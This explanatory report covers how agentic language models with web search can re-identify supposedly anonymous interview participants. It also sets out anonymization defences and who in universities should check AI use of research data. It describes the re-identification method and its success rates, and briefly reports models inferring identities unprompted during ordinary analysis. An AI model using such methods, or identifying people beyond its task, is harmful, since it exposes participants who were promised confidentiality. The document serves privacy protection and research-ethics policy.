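In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. An AI interviewer conducted them, and in 125 it asked scientists to describe a recent research project. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether widely available models could link these scientists to their publications.

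Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had a model pick out the transcripts that mentioned published work, which left 24. A model with web search then looked for publications that fitted each transcript and rated its confidence in each one. Its confidence in the best candidate was "very high" for seven transcripts. Li checked all seven by hand and accepted six. In the seventh, the scientist's paper was probably still under review, though the model had found earlier papers by many of the same authors.

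Li tried 24 transcripts in which scientists discussed published work and matched six to publications. That is 25% of those transcripts and 4.8% of all 125. A match does not always identify the speaker, because a paper may have several authors, but some of the matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one.

Each attempt to identify a scientist from a transcript cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes, so trying all 125 transcripts once would have cost at most about $63. Being identified could have harmed some of the scientists, who had doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might have broken a journal's or employer's rules.

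Li reported the results to Anthropic and suggested that it withdraw the interviews and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, an Anthropic spokesperson added that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

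Consent to publication is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic released the interviews without permission, but a weaker one to concerns about anonymity. The script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nobody would personally attribute people's answers to them, which they might reasonably have taken to mean that readers couldn't identify them. Advice to leave out identifying details is also hard to follow in an interview. Li found that participants often revealed a project piece by piece as they answered follow-up questions, until the combined details made it recognisable. A skilled interviewer would draw out a nurse's story in the same way.

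### A larger study

In February 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and the research programme MATS published a broader set of experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026). They mostly used people whose identities they could check. For example, they took users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and tested whether a model could still identify the users.

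In the table, recall is the share of the people being sought that the system correctly identified, and precision is the share of its guesses that were correct. A system can usually raise its precision by guessing only when it is more confident, but this lowers its recall.

| What the system had to match | People sought | Candidate pool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real names | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
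| Academics on Reddit to real names | 25 | Open web | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers to real names | 36 | Open web | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic's scientists to real names | 33 | Open web | 27% | 82% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 54% | 90% |
| The same LinkedIn profiles, with stricter guessing | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 99% |
| One person's comments in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |
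| The same film comments, with stricter guessing | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| One person's Reddit comments before and after a year's gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |

Of the 125 scientists interviewed, the team tried to identify only the 33 who had talked about their past research. The system named 11 of them, and the team judged nine of those names correct, which is 27% of the 33 but only 7.2% of all 125. No scientist confirmed a match, so both the recall and the precision depend on the team's own judgement.

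The other rates probably overstate the danger to a typical anonymous writer, because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity, and the edited profiles still included employers and cities. But language models still far outperformed an earlier matching technique, which found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users' accounts at 90% precision.

The film experiment gives the clearest evidence that people become easier to identify as they reveal more small details, and an hour-long interview contains many. When a person had mentioned only one film in both sets of comments, the system found 3.1% of matches at 90% precision. With ten or more shared films, it found 48.1%.

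### From public scientists to private nurses

These interviews were public, so anyone could try to identify the speakers. A transcript that a researcher sends to a provider under contract reaches far fewer people, and most of them have no reason to try. Scientists also publish descriptions of their work that closely match what they say in interviews. Few nurses publish such descriptions, though a news report, a lawsuit or a licensing board's decision may describe a fatal error.

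Later work supports the distinction between occupations. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviewees and found matches for 43 (3.4%) that held up over repeated runs. Scientists were more likely than other workers to be among them. Wen and Li then created 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people with public web pages, so that they knew the right answers. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li did not report results for nurses separately.

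A nurse's manager, however, could identify the nurse without searching the web. The manager has a staff list, the rota and the incident reports, and may remember the night in question. Matching is also easier when there are fewer candidates. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision rose from 55% among 89,000 candidates to 68% among 1,000 and 82% among 100.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula that shows how much the attacker's starting point matters:

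precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of transcripts whose speaker is on the attacker's list of candidates. Of those speakers, the attacker names a share T correctly and a share W wrongly. F is how often the attacker names someone when the speaker isn't on the list.

Suppose a system correctly identifies 50% of the people who have a match to find, names the wrong person for 5% of them, and names someone for 1% of the people who have no match. If a manager knows that every transcript came from her own nurses, everyone has a match, and about 91% of her guesses would be right. If a thief searches a large set of stolen chats for the same nurses, only one person in a thousand might have a match, and about 5% of the thief's guesses would be right. A thief who guessed only when more confident could do better. One of the systems Lermen and colleagues tested still found about 9% of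 matches, with 90% of its guesses right, when only one person in 10,000 had a match.

Wrong guesses do harm as well. If the manager disciplines the wrong nurse, the study has hurt someone who may never have taken part.

The researcher could also identify a nurse unintentionally. Wen and Li cite work by Ko and colleagues in which models inferred people's identities during ordinary analysis without being told to. A model with web search might look up an unusual accident while coding a transcript, which would send its search terms to a search company. The researcher should therefore turn off web search, which she doesn't need to find themes in interviews.

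### Why the risk grows

A transcript that is safe today may identify its participant in five years, as more information becomes public and models improve. The seventh scientist in Li's study may become identifiable when the paper comes out, and a nurse's case may reach court long after her interview. Wen and Li tested 12 model set-ups on 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, named the right person in 42% of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, did so in 95%. This selection inflates both figures, but the gap between them is still large.

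Three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of the 822 people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. A provider can block such requests on its own service, but it can't stop someone from running one of these models on a stolen transcript.

The Common Rule, as reproduced in ULM's *45 CFR 46 Subpart A*, requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years. UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, warns its researchers that information that isn't identifiable now might become identifiable later.

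Cheaper identification can also change the legal result even if the rules don't change. An investigator who can find a name in four minutes for fifty cents can arguably ascertain it "readily". Under the GDPR, the low cost makes it harder for a provider to argue that coded transcripts aren't personal data in its hands, particularly if it sells the model that could identify the speaker. No court appears to have decided this for interviews sent to an AI service.

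### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to make details less specific. A hospital might have 1,500 nurses, of whom a third work nights, one in fifty works on the burns unit and a fifth have more than twenty years' experience. If these traits are independent, about two nurses fit all three. Changing "the burns unit" to "a ward" raises the number who fit the description to about 100.

This works against a stranger with a staff list, but does little against a colleague who remembers the error.

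Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured how much research value such editing removes. They took 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that a model had already linked to a person or a small group, edited them in different ways, and had models with web search try to make the link again. They measured the remaining research value by pairing facts about each speaker with points the speaker had made, then counting how many pairs another model could recover from the edited text. These are the results against the most successful of their three attacking models.

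| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar identifiers | 40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One request to a model, with brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can't infer personal details | 12 | 66.3% |
| The team's own method, using a downloadable model | 7 | 76.1% |
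| Random word replacement, weak setting | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strong setting | 0 | 0% |

Masking names left three-quarters of these interviews identifiable. Random word replacement, a form of differential privacy, comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the setting that protected everyone also destroyed all the content the team measured. Detailed instructions to a model hid people less well than brief ones, probably because they also specified what the model should preserve.

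In the team's own method, a model with web search first lists the details that could identify the speaker. A model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. The program compares the result with the original to find the risky passages, restores the original wording elsewhere, and generates several replacements for those passages. It chooses the version that reveals the least, breaking ties in favor of the one that loses the least content.

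This is the best compromise in the table, but it has a drawback for confidential interviews. Although the rewriting can run on the researcher's own machine, the team sent the unedited interviews to an online model to find the risky details. That was harmless because the transcripts were already published. The nurse researcher would have to find those details herself or use a service approved for identifiable data.

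Most of the lost content was about who the speakers were. When the method hid only a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, it kept 95% to 97% of the points people had made but only 72% to 75% of the facts about them. This loss would matter in the nurse study if the researcher wanted to compare new nurses with experienced ones. She could avoid much of it by keeping each nurse's background in a table at the university and adding it back after the model returns the codes.

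Researchers can also replace true details with false ones. When Wen and Li did this in their 143 interviews, using plausible substitutes, average accuracy across the models fell from 75% to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also damage the data. Researchers studying medication errors can't swap one drug for another without recording every change, and a model that codes the altered text may find a pattern that wasn't in the original.

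Fully synthetic interviews would go further, since no nurse would have said any of the sentences, but they can still identify people if the underlying facts are true. The best models named about 48% of the people behind Wen and Li's artificial interviews, which were built on true facts. The rate would be lower for most participants, because Wen and Li chose people with public web pages. They also warn against treating the generated answers as evidence of anyone's views. The nurse researcher therefore couldn't use invented interviews to find out why nurses make mistakes, but she could reasonably use them to test her coding instructions, which would save her from uploading the real interviews again each time she changes the wording.

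Finally, researchers can test the edited transcripts by trying to identify their own participants. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile they investigated with web search, so testing twenty transcripts would cost at most about $80. The board should approve the test first, because researchers would be trying to name people who were promised confidentiality. The test should use only the edited text, run on a service approved for the original transcripts, and avoid web searches that would send a participant's story to an unapproved company.

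If the model names a nurse, the researcher knows that she has to edit the transcripts further. If it fails, she learns less, because the model didn't have the staff rota and next year's model may do better. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using several models. A more useful test for the nurse study would be to ask a retired nurse from the same hospital to read the edited transcripts and guess who is speaking. The participants would first have to agree to this, and the retired nurse would have to be bound by a confidentiality agreement. The researcher could then code the most recognisable interviews by hand instead of uploading them.

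## Who should check: the board, the security office or the researcher

Before the nurse researcher uploads anything, someone should compare what she promised the nurses with what the provider's contract allows. The ethics board has her consent form, and the university's security office has the contract. She can ask for both, but she also wants the coding finished and may not check them carefully. Universities divide the checking in different ways, and can easily end up with nobody making the comparison.

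### What each can judge

Ethics boards have the strongest claim to do the checking, because their job is to weigh risks to people and they can refuse a study. A security analyst can class twenty transcripts as sensitive, but a board member is more likely to ask what would happen to a nurse who admits in one of them that she never reported a mistake.

Many boards have had little technical help. Report on Research Compliance (2024), a trade newsletter, covered a discussion of AI at a professional conference in December 2023. Vanessa McCaffery, who administers Cornell University's board, said she was learning about AI on her own and was "kind of the AI nerd on the IRB staff right now". Donella Comeau, vice chair of the board at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, said that boards often don't get complete disclosures about AI, partly because of proprietary concerns. Two people's remarks from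 three years ago are weak evidence of how ready boards are today.

The security office knows the vendors and can read a retention clause. It may also be able to detect unreported uploads, as Eindhoven's council did by sampling its internet traffic. At the same conference, Mark Dredze, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI systems are no different from other online tools. In his view, the sender needs the rights, permissions and security to put the data there, and institutions already know how to check for these.

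Dredze is right about most of the technical work. But whether a researcher has permission depends partly on what participants agreed to, which a vendor's file won't show. Suppose the security office has correctly approved a chatbot for sensitive interviews, but the consent form promises nurses that only the research team will see their words. A board reviewer who sees "approved" and checks no further will let the researcher break that promise by uploading the interviews.

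Researchers know their data best. The nurse researcher can tell which story a ward manager would recognise and whether the coding needs the date. Unlike the board and the security office, she is also present at every upload. The objection to relying on her is that she benefits from a quick answer.

### What researchers told their boards

Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, studied researchers in human-computer interaction, which examines how people use computers. They analysed survey responses from 50 researchers who had used language models in their work, and interviewed 16 in October and November 2023. Of the 50, 30 had noticed ethical challenges in their latest project that used a model. Nineteen named data privacy, the most common challenge, and 10 named consent.

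Most of the researchers still saw no need to tell their ethics board about the models. Some regarded them as everyday tools, like a grammar checker. Others thought their use was too limited to justify the extra detail, or hadn't expected to use a model when they applied for approval. Those who did tell the board argued that the risk was minimal because participants already encounter harmful AI output in daily life. That argument addresses what a model might show participants, but not the information about them that the provider receives.

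In the survey, 25 people had used a model for writing papers and 24 for designing studies, but only 14 for collecting data and 13 for analysing it. This makes the finding less damning, because a board has little need to know about uses such as grammar checks. Kapania and colleagues don't report the number that matters here, which is how many people entered participants' data without telling their board.

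Some of the researchers were careful. One, who had used a model to suggest codes for interviews, said privacy was the team's main concern because transcripts often weren't supposed to go into ChatGPT. Another team discussed using language models for qualitative analysis and decided against it. But several interviewees put ethical questions aside because of limited funding, conference deadlines or pressure to publish. Some also feared that reporting AI use would make others doubt their work.

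Kapania and colleagues recruited through social media and personal contacts, which may have favoured people who were comfortable discussing their AI use. The study is also dated, because the interviews ended more than two years before Michigan's boards added AI questions to their application. A direct question deals with the first two reasons for not disclosing AI use, since researchers can no longer decide for themselves that a chatbot is too ordinary to mention. It does much less about the third, because a researcher who starts using AI a year after approval won't see the form again unless she files an amendment.

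The board can catch only the risky uses that researchers disclose, which limits the benefit of improving the board. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers disclose 40% of risky uses and the board spots the problem in 60% of those. It then catches 24% of all risky uses. Training that raised the board's success rate to 90% would bring the total to 36%, while doubling disclosure to 80% without extra training would bring it to 48%.

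### University guidance

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Academic Research*, Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025) examined what universities had told their researchers about generative AI. They searched for public guidance from the 146 American universities in the highest category of research activity and found suitable documents from 30. They collected the documents in July and August 2024, then counted how many covered each topic.

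| What the guidance contained | Universities, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Left the decision to use AI to the researcher | 28 |
| Warned about what people enter into AI tools | 26 |
| Warned about personally identifiable information | 18 |
| Warned specifically about data from human subjects | 10 |
| Stated who is accountable for AI use | 20 |
| Told lead researchers to discuss responsible use with their teams | 9 |
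| Set out a procedure for acquiring AI tools | 8 |

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the guidance puts the burden of compliance on individual researchers. The counts support this, since twenty universities stated who would be responsible for a lapse but only eight explained how to acquire a tool properly. One university warned that people who click "accept" on a provider's terms without the university's approval may be personally liable for complying with them. This warning is useful, but it doesn't give a doctoral student an approved tool.

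The sample leans towards well-funded universities, and the search excluded pages that only staff can open. The search may also have missed instructions that ethics boards publish separately from general AI guidance, so the count of ten for human subjects data could be too low. Several universities have since made their guidance more specific. Even so, making researchers responsible works only if they have a tool they are allowed to use and someone to ask about it.

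### Federal advice

In theory the federal government could settle much of this for every American board. An expert group, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), advised the health secretary on such questions. SACHRP approved *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* on 19 October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

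The advice is about research that develops or tests AI, often with medical records or social media posts. It doesn't consider researchers who send interviews to a finished commercial model, but some of it still applies. SACHRP observed that AI researchers were relying on exemptions not designed for AI, so much of their work was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It called the required re-examination of identifiability overdue. It also wanted consent forms to warn participants that removing identifiers no longer guarantees anonymity.

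The committee predicted a "patchwork of inconsistent protections" if each institution had to work out its own answer. Researchers who send interviews to AI services now face such a patchwork. Huang's approach differs from Frostburg State's rule, for example, so the nurses' protection would depend on where the researcher worked.

HHS terminated the committee on 31 March 2025, which removed the official body best placed to update the advice.

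### What wider exemptions could change

The department's current plans point towards less review. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule to reduce the burden on researchers and boards. The revision could include clearer terminology, wider exemptions for some low-risk research, and more flexible review of trivial ("de minimis") changes to approved studies.

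HHS did not seem close to publishing its Common Rule proposal this autumn. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists it at the proposed-rule stage, under a title that mentions exemptions and oversight by review boards. On 20 September Gill reported that the government was still working on it. The White House reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. Its *Executive Order Review Search Results* showed 173 items awaiting review, the latest received on 21 October, and the Common Rule proposal was not among them.

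Without a text, no one can know which studies would become exempt. If HHS removed the limited review that some exempt interview studies still need, for example, the federal rule would no longer require anyone to ask where those studies' transcripts go. Privacy law, Certificates of Confidentiality and the university's contracts would still apply, but someone at the university would have to notice that they were relevant.

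According to the Congressional Research Service, secondary research with identifiable information is exempt from the Common Rule if the HIPAA privacy rule covers it. A hospital researcher who wants to summarise old patient records with a model may therefore already deal mainly with the hospital's privacy procedures. The exemption wouldn't help the nurse researcher, who is collecting new interviews.

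The plan for trivial changes could matter more than the exemptions. A researcher who switches from hand coding to a commercial model might describe it as a change of software, since the questions and participants stay the same. If that counted as trivial, she might make the switch with little or no review, even though the amendment is often the board's only chance to learn of it. HHS could prevent this by stating that sending identifiable data to a new outside company is never a trivial change.

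The case for the revision is reasonable. According to the agenda notice that Gill quotes, HHS wants to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". A board that spent less time on harmless surveys would have more time for the nurses. But a study that consists only of conversations can look low-risk even though most of its danger lies in who ends up with the recordings. Exemptions based on what happens to participants during the study would not account for that risk. Universities could keep stricter rules, as Marymount does by reviewing all research that uses AI, but a looser federal rule would give them less reason to.

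### Bringing expertise to the board

Cornell's chief information security officer and a liaison to the university's lawyers regularly attend board meetings, and McCaffery called their attendance "really critical". Having someone who knows the contract answer questions from someone who has just read the consent form is the simplest way to make sure the two documents are compared.

The weakness of Cornell's arrangement is that most interview studies never reach a board meeting. The nurse study would probably go to a single reviewer, and the security officer would see it only if that reviewer thought to call. A university copying Cornell would need to give reviewers who work alone the same access to the security officer, perhaps by requiring a short consultation for any study that sends identifiable data to an outside model.

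Specialist AI reviewers are another option. Someone like Huang at Emory can tell an exaggerated fear from a real one, which saves everybody time. But a reviewer who knows how models work may not know what the university has agreed with OpenAI. Small colleges may also have nobody to appoint. At the conference, Comeau answered them by saying that her hospital was developing open-source tools with Harvard, MIT and others.

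The US Department of Veterans Affairs piloted extra questions about AI for review boards. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) criticise the pilot in *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* because it required researchers to describe, for example, how transparent their system was, but gave reviewers no criteria for judging the answers. They also object that the pilot measured reviewers' attitudes and didn't show that the questions changed any decision or protected anyone better. The first criticism also applies to many university forms, where a researcher can answer a question about security by writing "the data will be secure" without giving the reviewer any useful information.

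### The three-stage framework

Eto and colleagues propose matching the depth of review to how close an AI system is to affecting people. In stage 1, researchers train a system on existing data, and nobody acts on its output. In stage 2, people check whether the system behaves correctly but still don't use its output for real decisions. In stage 3, the output influences decisions about people, such as a patient's treatment or a student's course placement. The researchers would return to the board before each new stage.

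The framework has spread quickly, and Eto and colleagues count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls a three-stage framework of this kind an emerging gold standard. There is less evidence that it works. Eto and colleagues cite grateful comments from people who attended their presentations and reports that reviewers felt more confident, but they don't show that boards made better decisions. They found the same gap in the Veterans Affairs pilot.

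The stages don't fit the nurse study. The researcher isn't training a model, so stage 1 doesn't apply. She may check the AI's codes against her own, which resembles stage 2, but her aim is to learn about medication errors. Stage 3 covers AI in real use, yet no code the AI assigns will change how anyone treats a nurse. Because the framework ranks risk mainly by a system's output, a reviewer who followed it could conclude that the system affects nobody and needs little scrutiny, even though the nurses' risk comes from the data entered into the AI.

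Eto and colleagues designed the framework for AI under development, so this is a limit of scope more than a mistake. Parts of it would still help, such as the requirement that researchers state before development begins what the system will do, for whom, in what setting and within what limits. The nurse researcher could write: "ChatGPT Edu will suggest codes for twenty edited transcripts. Only the research team will use it, with web search off. It will not receive recordings, the list of names or any interview whose speaker has refused this use." A reviewer can check each of those statements but could not check "AI may assist with analysis".

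Two of the stage 3 safeguards also adapt well. Eto and colleagues want boards to consider whether a material change to a model needs fresh approval, which would apply if a provider replaced the model halfway through the coding. They also require a plan for shutting the system down at the end of a study. For an analysis tool, the plan would include a date for deleting the chats and uploaded files and the name of the person responsible.

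### Europe's separate duties

The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) divide the work among more parties than most of the American guidance that Ganguly and colleagues examined. The guidelines contain separate recommendations for researchers, their employers and their funders.

Researchers should find out who manages a tool, where it runs and what happens to the information they upload. They should not give other people's personal data to an external AI system without their consent, although, according to a footnote, the law may provide another basis. Organisations should offer training, keep track of how their staff use AI and, where possible and necessary, run tools that they govern themselves. Funders should ask applicants how they plan to use AI in the proposed research.

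The duty to provide tools is the most useful of these because it makes the employer partly responsible when a student with no approved service opens a personal account. The European Commission also wants organisations to let researchers disclose AI use without fear of adverse effects, a worry that Kapania and colleagues' interviewees expressed. A funder has an advantage over a board because it asks before awarding the money, when the researcher can still budget for a local server or human coders.

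No office can do all the checking, because participants may use AI tools too. The European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* adds advice about third parties who use AI, for example in meetings. Suppose a nurse joins a video interview from her hospital account and the hospital's AI assistant starts taking notes. Her employer may then hold a record of the interview, whatever the terms of the university's contract. The board and the security office won't be on the call, so only the researcher can notice the assistant and ask the nurse to turn it off or join from a personal device.

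None of the recommendations is addressed to ethics committees. The guidelines contain sensible principles but no procedure for deciding whether a study may send transcripts to a provider, so individual universities have to supply one. At Leeds, in Britain, researchers get permission only if they meet both a technical condition (using a university-hosted system) and an ethical one (a committee's authorisation). This rule also leaves them with far fewer tools.

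### Dividing the work

The board, the security office and the researcher know different things, so it makes sense to give each the questions it can answer and make one of them responsible for combining the answers. They might divide the work for the nurse study as follows.

| Question | Who answers it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Which details does the coding require? | Researcher | The transcripts |
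| Could a colleague recognise a nurse from the edited text? | Researcher, with a challenge from the board | The edited transcripts and knowledge of the hospital |
| How long may the provider keep flagged text, and who may read it? | Security office | The contract, and the exact product and functions |
| Can anyone at the nurses' workplace open the stored chats? | Security office | The list of account administrators |
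| Do those terms fit what the nurses agreed to? | Board | The consent form and the security office's answers |
| Has the plan changed since approval? | Researcher | A reminder when the analysis starts |

The board should put the answers together, because it alone has both the duty to protect participants and the power to refuse the study. To do this, it needs a few plain sentences from the security office instead of the word "approved", such as "OpenAI may keep flagged text for longer than 30 days, and its staff may read it." A reviewer who doesn't understand encryption can then quickly check whether those sentences conflict with the consent form.

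The security office would have to write those sentences only once for each service and update them when the terms change. The researcher's part takes longer, but she has to do most of it anyway to prepare the transcripts. The reminder takes the least work. When data collection is due to end, a board could send an automatic email asking whether the team now plans to use AI.

Exempt studies need a different check because a board member may never look at them. The security office could add a box to its request form where the researcher pastes the sentence from her consent form about who will see the data. If that sentence reads "only the research team", a security analyst with no training in research ethics can send her back to the board.
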